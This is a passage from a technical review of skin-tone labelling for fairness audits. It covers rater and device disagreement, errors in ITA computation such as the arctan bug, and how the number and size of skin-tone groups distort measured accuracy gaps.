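A simpler comparison, which doesn't depend on the formula, uses two pairs from the group, each with a Black and a White subject of similar measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all judged the White member of each pair to be lighter, and the lightness of the faces in the photographs did not explain the difference. Two pairs are very few, and something other than perceived race could contribute. For instance, redder lips make skin look lighter, and darker lips make it look darker. But Cook and colleagues cite an experiment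 by Levin and Banaji in which perceived race changed how light people judged grey-scale faces to be. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

The effect of race on the labels is an error if they are meant to record measured colour, but not necessarily if they are meant to record perceived tone. In either case, an auditor who uses these labels to compare "light" and "dark" faces is partly comparing White and Black people.

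### Who does the rating

The rater's own race had a much smaller effect. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than White raters for the same photographs. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to label images and found no significant link between the annotators' own skin tone and their labels. However, 78% of the annotators were White and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

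Schumann and colleagues compared skin-tone labels from raters in India and the United States. They photographed 19 people who together covered all ten Monk tones, in good and bad light, and Ellis Monk himself supplied the reference labels. Five professional photographers in each country labelled one well-lit and one poorly lit picture of nearly every subject. The team had considered using dermatologists, but in a pilot study some tried to judge the skin hidden under clothing, as they might with a patient. A dermatologist and a photographer could therefore label the same picture differently, because the dermatologist may be judging skin that the picture doesn't show.

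The photographers' labels provide only weak evidence that Indians and Americans judge skin tone differently. The researchers compared the two groups' labels for each of 36 pictures and found three differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. Two of the three pictures showed the same person, whom the Indian photographers mostly placed in tones 3 to 5 and the American photographers in tones 5 to 7.

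A larger test used trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines, with five people per country labelling each picture. Labels differed between countries by more than chance would explain, but the median label from all five countries was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 subjects. Labels also differed between countries on 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs from the internet, although with so many faces even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

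Schumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use annotators from several regions and to collect ten labels for a difficult image instead of the usual three. This can be expensive, as their own crowdsourced labels cost roughly $780,000. Pooling labels cancels errors that differ between raters, such as a tendency in one country to choose darker tones, but not errors that all raters share. Cook and colleagues had about 250 raters of several races label each photograph on each scale, and the subject's race still affected the labels.

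### How far raters agree

Measured agreement between labellers depends heavily on who is in the photographs, though high agreement is often taken as a sign of good labels. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured. The rest includes disagreement between labellers. The measure runs from 0 for no consistency to 1 for perfect agreement.

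Suppose that raters' errors on the Monk scale have a variance of 1, so labels are typically off by about one tone. If the people photographed are spread evenly over the ten tones, the variance between people is 8.25 and the intraclass correlation is 8.25 / (8.25 + 1) = 0.89. If their skin tones are more alike, with a variance of 1, the same errors give a correlation of only 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

This helps to reconcile two results that look contradictory. In the experiment by Schumann and colleagues, crowd annotators reached intraclass correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the country and the lighting. Agreement was far lower in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), where three annotators labelled photographs of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. The intraclass correlation for the average of their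 ratings was 0.66 on the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.64 on the Monk scale. These values correspond to slightly under 0.4 for a single annotator, which is the figure comparable with the crowd's.

The hospital's patients were less varied than a group chosen to cover the whole Monk scale. Almost half identified as White, and the most common self-ratings were Fitzpatrick II and Monk 4. The annotators also had less information, because they saw only a cropped forehead or cheek. That probably made a difference, since Barrett and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more on portraits than on pictures of skin conditions that showed little or none of the face. Labellers who see a whole face have more clues about the lighting, but they also see the person's apparent race, so some of the extra agreement could come from a shared bias.

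Cu and colleagues showed each cropped image three times per scale, in random order, so they could also check whether annotators agreed with themselves.

| What the statistic compares | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's repeated ratings (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| The order in which annotators rank patients (Kendall's W) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The labels that different annotators give (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
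| Labels from the best-matched pair (weighted kappa) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Labels from the worst-matched pair (weighted kappa) | 0.29 | 0.30 |

All of these statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement. Each annotator was consistent, and the three largely agreed about who was darker than whom, yet they often chose different labels. This can happen when annotators use different parts of the scale. If one gives four patients tones 3, 4, 5 and 6 and another gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, they rank the patients identically but never give the same patient the same tone. An auditor who counts tone 7 and above as dark would find nobody in the dark group with the first annotator's labels and two people with the second's. Cu and colleagues had only three annotators, so they could not say how common such differences are, and the confidence intervals for their intraclass correlations ran from 0.02 to above 0.8.

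Medical training doesn't eliminate disagreement over skin-tone labels. Schumann and colleagues report that 71% to 85% of crowd labels fell within one Fitzpatrick type of a dermatologist's label for the dermatology atlas images that Groh and colleagues labelled in 2021. In a later comparison, three board-certified dermatologists, two crowdsourcing methods and an algorithm that calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) from pixels assigned types to 460 images of skin conditions. The dermatologists agreed with the crowds about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreed less well with the algorithm.

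### Do annotators avoid the ends of the scale?

The patients in San Francisco also rated their own skin tone, using printed colour charts but no mirror. Annotators tended to give darker labels to patients who called themselves light and lighter labels to those who called themselves dark. Cu and colleagues subtracted each patient's self-rating from the annotators' consensus and correlated the difference with the self-rating. The correlations were −0.82 on the Fitzpatrick scale and −0.84 on the Monk scale, which suggests that annotators favour the middle of the scale.

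Random error in the self-ratings can create the same pattern. Suppose two patients both have skin of exactly tone 5, but one rates their own skin 7 and the other rates it 3. Annotators who correctly label both patients 5 will appear to pull the ratings towards the middle, because their label is two tones lighter than the first self-rating and two tones darker than the second.

The size of this effect follows from the way the comparison works. Call the annotators' score A and the patient's score S. The correlation is between A − S and S, so S appears on both sides, once with a minus sign. If A and S are equally spread out and correlate with each other at r, then

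correlation of (A − S) with S = −√((1 − r) / 2)

This gives a correlation of −0.32 when r is 0.8, −0.50 when r is 0.5, and −0.71 even when the annotators' and patients' scores are unrelated. A strong negative correlation is therefore unsurprising, but a value of −0.82 also requires the annotators' scores to be less spread out than the patients'.

Compression towards the middle would do that, and so would averaging. The consensus pools repeated ratings by three people, which cancels much of their random error, while each patient gave one rating per scale. In the extreme case where the consensus is exactly right, A − S consists entirely of the patient's error. The correlation is then −√n, where n is the share of the variation in self-ratings that comes from error. If error makes up 67% of that variation, the correlation is −0.82, and 71% gives −0.84. (These formulas are for ordinary correlations,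 and Cu and colleagues used rank correlations, so the match is approximate.)

Error shares of about 70% are high but possible for people without a mirror in a fairly uniform group. Cook and colleagues studied more varied volunteers and could not explain 43% of the variation in their Monk self-ratings. So the arithmetic explains much, and possibly all, of the correlation in San Francisco. Annotators may still avoid the extremes, but this comparison can't show that they do.

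Cu and colleagues also report regression slopes on patients' self-ratings of −0.73 for Fitzpatrick and −0.82 for Monk. The note to their regression table describes the outcome as the difference between the annotators' scores and the self-ratings. On that reading, annotators' scores rose by about 0.27 of a Fitzpatrick type or 0.18 of a Monk tone for each step darker that patients rated themselves. The paper states instead that darker self-ratings went with lighter annotator scores, which would follow from these slopes only if the outcome were the annotators' score alone.

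A separate measurement of each patient's skin would help distinguish compression from error, because the researchers could check the annotators' labels against it instead of against the self-ratings.

### Checking labels against devices

Such a check needs a reliable device, and devices can also give different readings. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026), 52 people in Canada rated their own Fitzpatrick type, an experimenter also rated it, and each participant chose a Pantone swatch together with the experimenter. The team then measured the skin color of each participant's forehead with a Delfin colorimeter and a Nix spectrophotometer.

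Self-ratings and experimenters' ratings correlated at 0.95, much better agreement than in San Francisco. The team had deliberately recruited people with very light and very dark skin, which raises correlations. The ratings still differed at the light end, where eight people called themselves type I but experimenters gave that type to only three. Both methods put five people in type VI. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that observers avoid the lightest category, though not the darkest.

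The Pantone swatches people chose had an average ITA of 26°, compared with 15° for the Delfin readings, so the chosen colours were too light, judged by the Delfin readings. The Nix readings averaged −21°. They were darker than the Delfin readings for every participant, by 36° on average, and one participant who had reported type I skin had a Nix reading of −32°, which is in the "dark" class.

Each device gave nearly the same reading when the team repeated a measurement, and the two devices' readings correlated at 0.91. Like the San Francisco annotators, the devices were consistent and ranked people similarly but placed them at different points on the scale. The Nix found nine people with an ITA below −50°, and the Delfin found two. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues tested only one unit of each model, so they could not tell whether the fault lay with the model or the individual unit. They recommend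 checking one method against another, which would at least have exposed the problem here.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Most labelled image datasets record a single skin tone for each person, often the median or the majority choice. A face that every annotator labelled as tone 6 then looks the same in the data as one that different annotators labelled 4, 6 and 8. An auditor therefore can't identify the faces that annotators disagreed on, or check whether a performance gap between skin tones depends on them.

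FACET, Meta's test set, keeps more of this information by publishing how many times the annotators chose each tone (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Three annotators labelled each person and were instructed to choose at least two neighbouring Monk tones. The annotators came from Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines, Taiwan and the United States, and had to pass a training test first.

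If the three annotators choose tones 5 and 6, 6 and 7, and 6 and 7, the record has one vote for tone 5, three for tone 6 and two for tone 7. An auditor who counts tones 7 and up as dark can see that a third of the votes are for dark tones. They could count the person as one-third dark, or leave out such cases and see whether the gap changes.

FACET's skin-tone groups overlap because the same person can count towards several tones. Its ten tones cover 10%, 41%, 53%, 54%, 44%, 33%, 18%, 10%, 6% and 3% of its people, which adds up to 272%. Gustafson and colleagues tested a program that finds people in pictures, and its average recall fell from 75.5 for tone 1 to 72.6 for tone 10. Neighbouring tones share many of the same people, so the decline is smooth partly because of the labelling method.

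Vote counts also don't show whether votes spread out because each annotator was unsure or because confident annotators disagreed. To separate the two, Barrett and colleagues asked each annotator to mark the lightest and darkest plausible tones on a continuous scale. The width of that range measures how unsure one annotator is, and the differences between annotators' ranges measure how much they disagree. In their experiment, annotators generally gave narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light than when it ran from light to dark, except for pictures of skin conditions labelled with Fitzpatrick colours. The type of picture affected how much annotators agreed, but the order of the scale did not.

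Publishing the individual labels gives other researchers the most ways to analyze them. Schumann and colleagues released theirs with each annotator's country, so others can check whether a conclusion based on labels from annotators in Ghana also holds with labels from annotators in Hungary.

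## How software computes skin tone from pixels

Human skin-tone labels are slow and expensive to collect, and many widely used image collections have none, so auditors often compute skin tone from the pixels instead. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) reviewed published methods in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* and found that researchers use the individual typology angle (ITA) most often.

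Much of this work concerns dermatoscopic images, which are close-ups of moles and other lesions taken through a lit magnifier called a dermatoscope. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs one of the largest public archives of these images, but the archive doesn't record patients' skin tone. To label the images by skin tone, a program has to find healthy skin, correct for the lighting, convert the colours to CIELAB, compute the ITA, reduce it to one value per image and assign a skin type.

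### From pixels to a type

A mole is usually darker than the skin around it, so including it in the measurement makes the patient's skin seem darker than it is. Hairs and the black corners of some images have the same effect. In *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to outline lesions and used only the pixels outside the outline. Mistakes in the outlines changed the individual typology angle (ITA) by an average of 0.4° on ISIC's 2018 collection and 3.6° on ordinary clinical photographs. The larger error is about half the width of the paper's narrowest skin-tone classes.

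Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, used a quicker method. Their program digitally removes hair, takes eight small square patches from around the edges of the image and keeps the one with the highest ITA, assuming that healthy skin is lighter than a lesion. But Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, point out that dark-skinned people often have light hairs or areas of skin that have lost pigment. The program could pick a patch containing either and label the patient's skin as lighter than it is.

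Lighting is harder to correct for. A pixel's brightness depends roughly on the share of light the skin reflects multiplied by the amount of light that falls on it. Skin that reflects 60% of the light can therefore look the same as skin that reflects 30% under a lamp twice as strong. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) uses the whole scene, instead of just the cropped face, to estimate the lighting in photographs of faces, but a close-up of a mole has no surrounding scene to use.

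Some programs apply "grey-world" white balancing, which adjusts red, green and blue until the average colour of the picture is a neutral grey. This is reasonable for a street scene with many colours, but a lesion image is mostly skin. In the extreme case, where evenly coloured skin fills the image, the correction would turn everything grey. b* would fall to zero, and the ITA would be 90° or −90°, depending only on whether L* was above or below 50.

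Software can correct colour better when the picture contains a known colour. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) describes correcting face photographs by their standard grey backgrounds, and *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026) describes calibrating a camera against Pantone skin swatches measured with a spectrophotometer. Auditors of an old archive rarely have such a reference. Without one, the same person can look much lighter in one photograph than in another. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues reduced this variation only by controlling how the photographs were taken.

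Converting pixels to CIELAB requires an assumption about what counts as white. Howard and colleagues used a standard daylight. If the real light was yellower and the camera didn't compensate, b* will be too high. But in practice, brightness affects ITA most. Kinyanjui and colleagues found that ITA correlated at 0.96 with the average grey level of the skin pixels in the 2018 collection, so anything that darkens an image also lowers its ITA.

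The program then has to turn thousands of pixels into one number. Suppose half the skin in an image is well lit, with L* = 65 and b* = 12, and the other half is in shadow, with L* = 45 and the same b*. The two halves have ITAs of 51° and −23°. The table shows three ways to combine them and the skin type each gives under Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's thresholds.

| Rule | ITA of the image | Type |
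|---|---|---|
| Average the ITAs of all the pixels | 14° | V |
| Average L* and b* first, then compute the ITA | 23° | IV |
| Use only the lightest area | 51° | II |

Some methods preserve the variation in skin colour within an image instead of reducing it to a single number. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) measures how far the distribution of all the pixels' ITAs lies from a fixed reference at −30°. *MST-AI* (Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of skin colours in an image with a distribution for each Monk tone. With both methods, a badly lit image still yields a distribution that is too dark.

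Even a program that handled all these steps perfectly would then have to assign a type using one of the competing ITA threshold tables.

### How arctan turns light skin dark

A common programming choice can also put very light skin in the darkest group. The ITA formula divides L* − 50 by b* and takes the arctangent of the result. The lamp, dermatoscope or camera can give an image a bluish tint, which makes b* negative. For a pale patch of skin with L* = 70 and b* = −5, the ratio is 20 / −5 = −4. The arctangent of −4 is about −76°, which is in the darkest group.

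The error arises because the ratio doesn't show which of the two numbers is negative. A dark patch with L* = 30 and b* = 5 has a ratio of −20 / 5, which is also −4, so the ordinary arctan function returns −76° for both patches. The arctan2 function, which most programming languages provide, takes the two numbers separately. It returns about 104° for the pale patch, which is in the lightest type, and −76° for the dark one.

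A slight change in tint can cause the error. At L* = 70, changing b* from 1 to −1 moves the arctan result from 87° to −87°, which changes the classification from the lightest skin type to the darkest. With arctan2, the result moves only from 87° to 93°.

### One classifier, three conclusions

Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, found this error when they compared four published ITA methods on ISIC18, the archive's 2018 collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia. Kinyanjui and colleagues' method used lesion outlines, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's used patches, the third picked out skin by its colour, and the fourth used grey-world white balancing. The methods produced clearly different mixes of skin types, even with the same thresholds. The published figures for the fourth method total 107%, with 43.2%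 of the images classed as darker and 63.8% as lighter.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's program used arctan to compute skin tone. When Kalb and colleagues reran it with arctan2, about 2,160 images (21.6%) moved from a darker type to the lightest. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had noticed an implausible number of type VI (the darkest) labels in other ISIC collections and suspected dark lighting, but the arctan error probably explains many of them.

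Kalb and colleagues then tested how the labels affect a fairness audit. They trained a neural network to sort the lesions into seven diagnoses and grouped its predictions by skin type in three ways. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases the network gets right within each diagnosis, averaged across the diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Source of the skin-type labels | Balanced accuracy of the same predictions |
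|---|---|
| Lesion outlines | Falls from type I to type IV |
| Lightest patch, with arctan | Lower for types I and VI than for the types between |
| Lightest patch, with arctan2 | Worst for type I, and generally higher for darker types |

An auditor using the first set of labels would conclude that the network performs worse on darker skin. Using the corrected patch labels, the same auditor would conclude nearly the opposite, although the network and its predictions are the same.

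The collection probably couldn't show which labels were right. The outline method and the corrected patch method agreed that about 99% of the images showed skin of Fitzpatrick type III or lighter. They agreed on type IV or darker for only eight images. Kalb and colleagues showed these eight dark photographs to a dermatologist, who thought the skin in them was probably type III or lighter. Many of the other "dark" labels came from hair, or from unusual sites such as the tongue or ears, where the program had failed to find ordinary skin.

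The apparent decline in accuracy under the first set of labels may therefore come from images that are hard to classify for other reasons, such as shadow or hair. Kinyanjui and colleagues earlier found no clear link between skin tone and accuracy in the same collection. If the collection contains almost no images of dark skin, that result is also weak evidence about accuracy on dark skin.

Errors like these can also affect attempts to remove bias. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used their automatic labels to train lesion classifiers to ignore skin tone, and the best version scored higher than the ordinary classifier on every test set. But if many "dark" labels marked a bluish tint or poor lighting, the classifier may have learned to ignore those instead. That could still be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method had reduced skin-tone bias. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei called for further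 analysis of where the improvement came from.

### Later tests of ITA

Kalb and colleagues showed that the methods disagreed, but they had no reliable measurements to show how inaccurate each one was. Benčević, Šojo and Galić avoided this problem by using 10,000 computer-generated dermatoscopic images. The program that generated the images set the amount of melanin, the main skin pigment, and used 18 kinds of lighting. A good measure of skin tone should change with the amount of melanin but stay the same under different lighting.

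| Method | Variation in ITA explained by melanin | Explained by melanin and lighting together | Balanced accuracy for the six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion outlines | 50% | 72% | 29% |
| Most common skin colour | 47% | 68% | 29% |
| Lightest patch, calibrated | 39% | 70% | 27% |
| Neural network | not tested | not tested | 72% |

The first method used the true outline of every lesion, so none of its error came from mistaking a lesion for skin. Lighting still accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in its ITAs. The paper's abstract calls the first two methods "lighting-invariant", which is an overstatement, although both were less sensitive to lighting than the patch method.

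Random guessing among six types would give a balanced accuracy of 17%, and the ITA thresholds did only a little better. The neural network, which predicted the type directly from the image, did far better. But the researchers trained it on images from the same drawing program and blurred the images heavily to keep it from learning the program's quirks. They didn't test it on real skin.

Alipour and colleagues used real photographs from a Brazilian collection with widely varying lighting. They cut out 920 patches of healthy skin by hand, so the software did not have to find the skin, and compared each patch's ITA type with the Fitzpatrick type a dermatologist had given the patient. The two matched for only 22.9% of the patches. Labelling every patch type II, the most common type, would have matched the dermatologist's type 51.3% of the time.

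| Fitzpatrick type | Patches | Average ITA |
|---|---|---|
| I | 110 | 49° |
| II | 472 | 45° |
| III | 277 | 43° |
| IV | 46 | 44° |
| V | 12 | 31° |
| VI | 3 | −19° |

Different thresholds would not solve this, because types I to IV have nearly the same average ITA and their values overlap heavily. Lighting caused some of the errors. A shaded patch from a type I patient had an ITA of −7°, while an overexposed patch from a type IV patient had an ITA of 79°.

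Lighting can't explain all the mismatches. Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, so even a perfect colour measurement would not always match them. Separating the two causes would require a colorimeter reading for each patient. Alipour and colleagues also argue that lighting disturbs ITA more in dark skin, where L* is already low, but their sample contains only fifteen patches of types V and VI, too few to establish this.

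### Training a network on colorimeter readings

Researchers can use colorimeter readings to train a program on measured skin colour. Weir and colleagues collected readings from 64 people at a cancer centre and found that ITA computed from images agreed poorly with ITA from the readings. In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) used the same people's images and readings to train a neural network that predicts the colorimeter's L*, a* and b* values from a whole image. They trained it to minimise the colour difference (ΔE) between its prediction and the real reading, then computed the ITA from the predicted colour.

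The researchers tested the network only on people whose images it had not been trained on. Its ITAs had an intraclass correlation of 94% with the colorimeter's. On the same images, the lightest-patch method reached 58% and a method that picks the most common colour reached 44%. Repeated colorimeter readings around the same lesion had a correlation of 98% with each other, which is about the highest any program could reach.

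This approach removes several steps that caused trouble in 2023. Nobody has to write rules for choosing or averaging pixels, and the network can learn how the images differ from real skin colour. It also doesn't need white balancing. When the researchers tried white balancing with a companion network that predicts Fitzpatrick types, agreement with dermatologists fell slightly, from a kappa of 53% to 51%.

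It is less clear how well the network works at other centres, because all 64 people came from one centre. The older methods had no comparable chance to adapt to that centre's equipment. The colorimeter readings came only from healthy skin, so the researchers couldn't check the ITAs for images of lesions.

The 94% figure also depends on the wide range of skin colours in the test. As with human labels, the same errors produce a lower correlation when people's skin colours are more alike. If a collection's true ITAs were only half as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 80%.

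The companion network is less accurate than the one for ITA. On average, it rated type I skin 1.2 types too dark and type VI skin 0.85 types too light. Some of this error is unavoidable because the network cannot predict a type lighter than I or darker than VI. When the researchers applied it to the 33,126 images in ISIC's 2020 collection, it put only 0.9% of them in types V and VI. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the network tends to rate dark skin too light, but the result still supports Kalb and colleagues' suspicion that images of dark skin are scarce in the archive.

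### Training a classifier on human labels

Colorimeter readings are rarely available for photographs of faces, so researchers usually train face classifiers on human labels. Matias and colleagues trained a neural network, SkinToneNet, to assign one of the ten Monk tones to a photograph. It matched the human label exactly for 43% of the images and came within one tone for 87%. An older ITA-based program did no better than random guessing on the same images.

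The network's scores are close to the agreement between human annotators, since pairs of annotators in the same project chose the same tone 39% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. But a single annotator labelled all 3,564 people in the collection, while two others labelled only a sample of 1,000. A network trained on these labels learns how that one annotator uses the scale. Its accuracy fell on images that other people had labelled. On FACET, for example, it matched the label exactly for 27% of the images and came within one tone for 70%. Differences in the photographs and in the annotators' habits could both explain the drop.

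Matias and colleagues also found that the network's balanced accuracy was about 90% when photographs of the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same network scored only 36% on people it had never been trained on. It had apparently learned to recognize individuals or their surroundings, so for their main results the researchers kept all of a person's photographs in either the training or the test data.

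On a measure that gives rarer tones more weight, SkinToneNet came within one tone of the correct one 90% of the time when given the full photograph and 76% when given only the skin. The surroundings may help it allow for the lighting, but they may also provide shortcuts. Many of the darkest-skinned people came from one collection of African faces, and many of those with tones 3 and 4 came from two other collections, so a network could learn to guess the tone from each collection's style. Heat maps by Matias and colleagues show that SkinToneNet relies mainly on the face and nearby skin, which makes the background a less likely shortcut. The heat maps can't rule out the use of facial features associated with race.

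A classifier can inherit errors from its human labels. Annotators' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of training images, so the network can end up more consistent than any one annotator, but systematic errors remain. Cook and colleagues found that people rated White faces about two Monk tones lighter than Black faces with the same measured skin tone. Training on such ratings would push a network toward making the same distinction. Matias and colleagues told their annotators not to consider race, but without colorimeter readings they couldn't check whether the instruction worked.

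Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, faced a similar problem with six broader categories, from "pale" to "dark". Annotators judged what each person's skin would look like without the effects of lighting, and Lu kept only the images on which at least four of the six annotators agreed. An ITA program matched their labels for 25% of the images. Five open multimodal models, which take both text and images, matched 40% to 49%, though newer models have long since overtaken them. A network trained on the labels matched 74%.

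Lu left out images that people disagreed about, which made the task easier and partly explains the 74% accuracy. About three quarters of the remaining images came from an image generator. A generated face has no real skin to measure, so its "true" skin tone can only be what the annotators believed it to be. High accuracy on these images shows that the network can reproduce the annotators' judgements, including any biases they share.

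Photographs of people whose skin color has been measured would allow a more direct test. Busch, Kibler and colleagues (2026), in *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, took colorimeter readings from 80 people and photographed each at five exposure levels, from a quarter of the normal exposure to four times as much. Since the person's skin stays the same, any change in a program's skin-tone estimate between photographs must be an error. The collection is still growing, but so far the darkest of its ten skin-tone classes is empty and the lightest contains only two people.

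## How the number of categories hides or exaggerates a gap

Once every image has a skin-tone label, an auditor has to decide how many groups to compare. A few wide groups can hide a failure on some skin tones by averaging it with better results on others, while many small groups can produce gaps by chance. Either effect could explain why Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues found a larger accuracy gap in lesion classifiers with six skin-tone groups than with three.

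### Wide groups average a failure away

Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of people with Monk tones 1 to 7, 93% of those with tone 8, 88% with tone 9 and 80% with tone 10. The test set has equal numbers of people with each tone. The table shows how the max-min gap changes when an auditor groups the same results differently.

| Groups | Number of groups | Lowest accuracy | Max-min gap |
|---|---|---|---|
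| Each tone separately | 10 | 80% | 15 points |
| Tones 1–9 and tone 10 | 2 | 80% | 14 points |
| Neighbouring pairs (1–2, 3–4 and so on) | 5 | 84% | 11 points |
| Tones 1 to 7 separately, 8–10 together | 8 | 87% | 8 points |
| Tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | 3 | 87% | 8 points |
| Tones 1–5 and 6–10 | 2 | 90.2% | 4.8 points |

Splitting the scale in half gives the smallest gap because tones 6 and 7, where the classifier works well, share a group with the three tones where it doesn't. The group's scores of 95, 95, 93, 88 and 80 average 90.2.

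The measured gap depends on where the boundaries fall as well as how many there are. In the table, one scheme with eight groups shows a gap of 8 points while another with two shows 14, because the eight groups split the tones on which the model performs well and merge those on which it performs poorly. Real schemes can have this flaw. Kinyanjui and colleagues sorted images into eight classes by ITA, but only one class covered everyone at 10° or below.

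Merging groups can shrink the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can't increase it. A merged group's accuracy is a weighted average of the original groups' accuracies, so it always lies between them.

Because the accuracy of a merged category is weighted by the number of people with each tone, merging hides more of the gap when the darkest tones are rare. Suppose the darker half of the test set has 400 people with tone 6, 300 with tone 7, 200 with tone 8, 80 with tone 9 and 20 with tone 10. The classifier's accuracy on that half is 93.7%, and the gap between the halves falls from 4.8 points to 1.3, even though the classifier still fails on one in five people with tone 10.

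Dermatology studies still often divide skin tones into two wide groups. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a review of many studies, pooled fairness results only for comparisons of Fitzpatrick types I to III with types IV to VI. In a 2026 conference abstract, Parikh used the same two groups for 4,320 images because there were too few of types V and VI, and found similar performance in both groups. Similar performance across such wide groups doesn't rule out a problem confined to type VI.

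Wide groups might also affect how well a model learns. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained separate lesion classifiers on types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. They scored each by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The classifier trained on types I–II reached 0.87 on new images of those types, while one trained on a mixture of types I to IV reached only 0.84.

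Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to the coarser labels, but it could simply come from having fewer training images of types I–II. They kept every training set at 165 images, so the mixture held only about half as many images of those types. In practice, merging two groups would usually give a developer more training images.

### Small groups produce gaps by chance

Now suppose that a classifier is right 90% of the time for everyone, whatever their skin tone. An auditor tests it on 1,000 images, divided equally among the groups. In a group of n images, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true 90% by about one standard error:

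standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

For 100 images, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Some groups will get easier images than others by chance. This alone produces an average gap between the best and worst groups of about 1.13 standard errors with two groups, 2.53 with six and 3.08 with ten.

| Number of groups | Images in each | Standard error | Average gap from chance alone | The same with 10,000 images |
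|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 167 | 2.3 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.0 points | 9.2 points | 2.9 points |

An unbiased classifier therefore shows an average gap of 9.2 points between the highest and lowest scores among ten groups. The gap grows with the number of groups because each group has fewer images, which makes its score less certain, and because there are more scores from which to pick the highest and lowest. Using ten times as many images reduces this chance gap only by a factor of about three, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

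Chance has less effect on a large gap. If the classifier with the true 15-point gap had 100 test images of each tone, its observed gap would average about 18 points. So an observed gap of 18 points between ten groups of this size is strong evidence of a real problem, but a gap of 9 points is no evidence of one.

Sampling error is a bigger problem when groups are unequal in size. At 90% accuracy, the score for a group of 20 images has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the smallest groups will often have both the best and the worst scores by chance. In skin-tone audits, the smallest groups are usually those with the darkest skin. Dividing the images by gender and age as well makes the groups even smaller. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for finding the most affected combination of attributes. The number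 of samples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

The number of images can also overstate how much information a test set contains. The collection used in *Evaluation Framework for Bruise Detection* (Aminfar, Scafide and colleagues, 2026) includes several photographs of the same bruise. The detector's precision score was 0.82 on bruises that also appeared in the training photographs and 0.70 on new bruises, so photographs of one bruise have a lot in common.

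Suppose a group has 150 photographs, ten each of 15 bruises, and the detector's results on two photographs of the same bruise correlate at 0.5. The group then has an effective size of

150 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 27

A 10% failure rate in 150 independent photographs has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 16%. With only 27 photographs, the interval is about 3% to 27%. Aminfar and colleagues did better than most by giving intervals for each of six skin tones, with 120 to 188 images per tone, but their method treats every image as independent.

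Repeating an experiment doesn't necessarily rule out chance gaps between small skin-tone groups. Shah and colleagues tested each model on 50 images per group. With so few images, a gap of about 10 points could arise by chance in a single run if accuracy is 80%. They ran everything 20 times with different random splits and averaged the results, but they had only 216 images of types V and VI in total, and one run could use 215 of them. Averaging reduced the variation between splits, but the results still depended on which 216 images the collections happened to contain.

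### Subtracting the noise

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to summarise differences between groups, including the max-min difference, the max-min ratio and the variance. In simulated tests of 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the differences on average. A group that scores too high by chance and one that scores too low both move the scores further apart, so their errors don't cancel out.

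For the variance, Lum and colleagues worked out the exact size of the error. Write a group's observed score as Y = μ + e, where μ is the model's true score for that group and e is the error due to chance. This error averages zero and has variance σ², the square of the standard error. With K groups, the variance between the observed scores is

V = (ΣY² − K × Ȳ²) / (K − 1)

where Ȳ is the mean of the scores and Σ means a sum over all the groups. Over many repeated tests, chance adds σ² to the average value of each Y², and so adds Σσ² to the first term. It also makes the mean Ȳ vary, which adds Σσ²/K to the second term. The difference between these is

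Σσ² − Σσ²/K = (K − 1) × Σσ²/K

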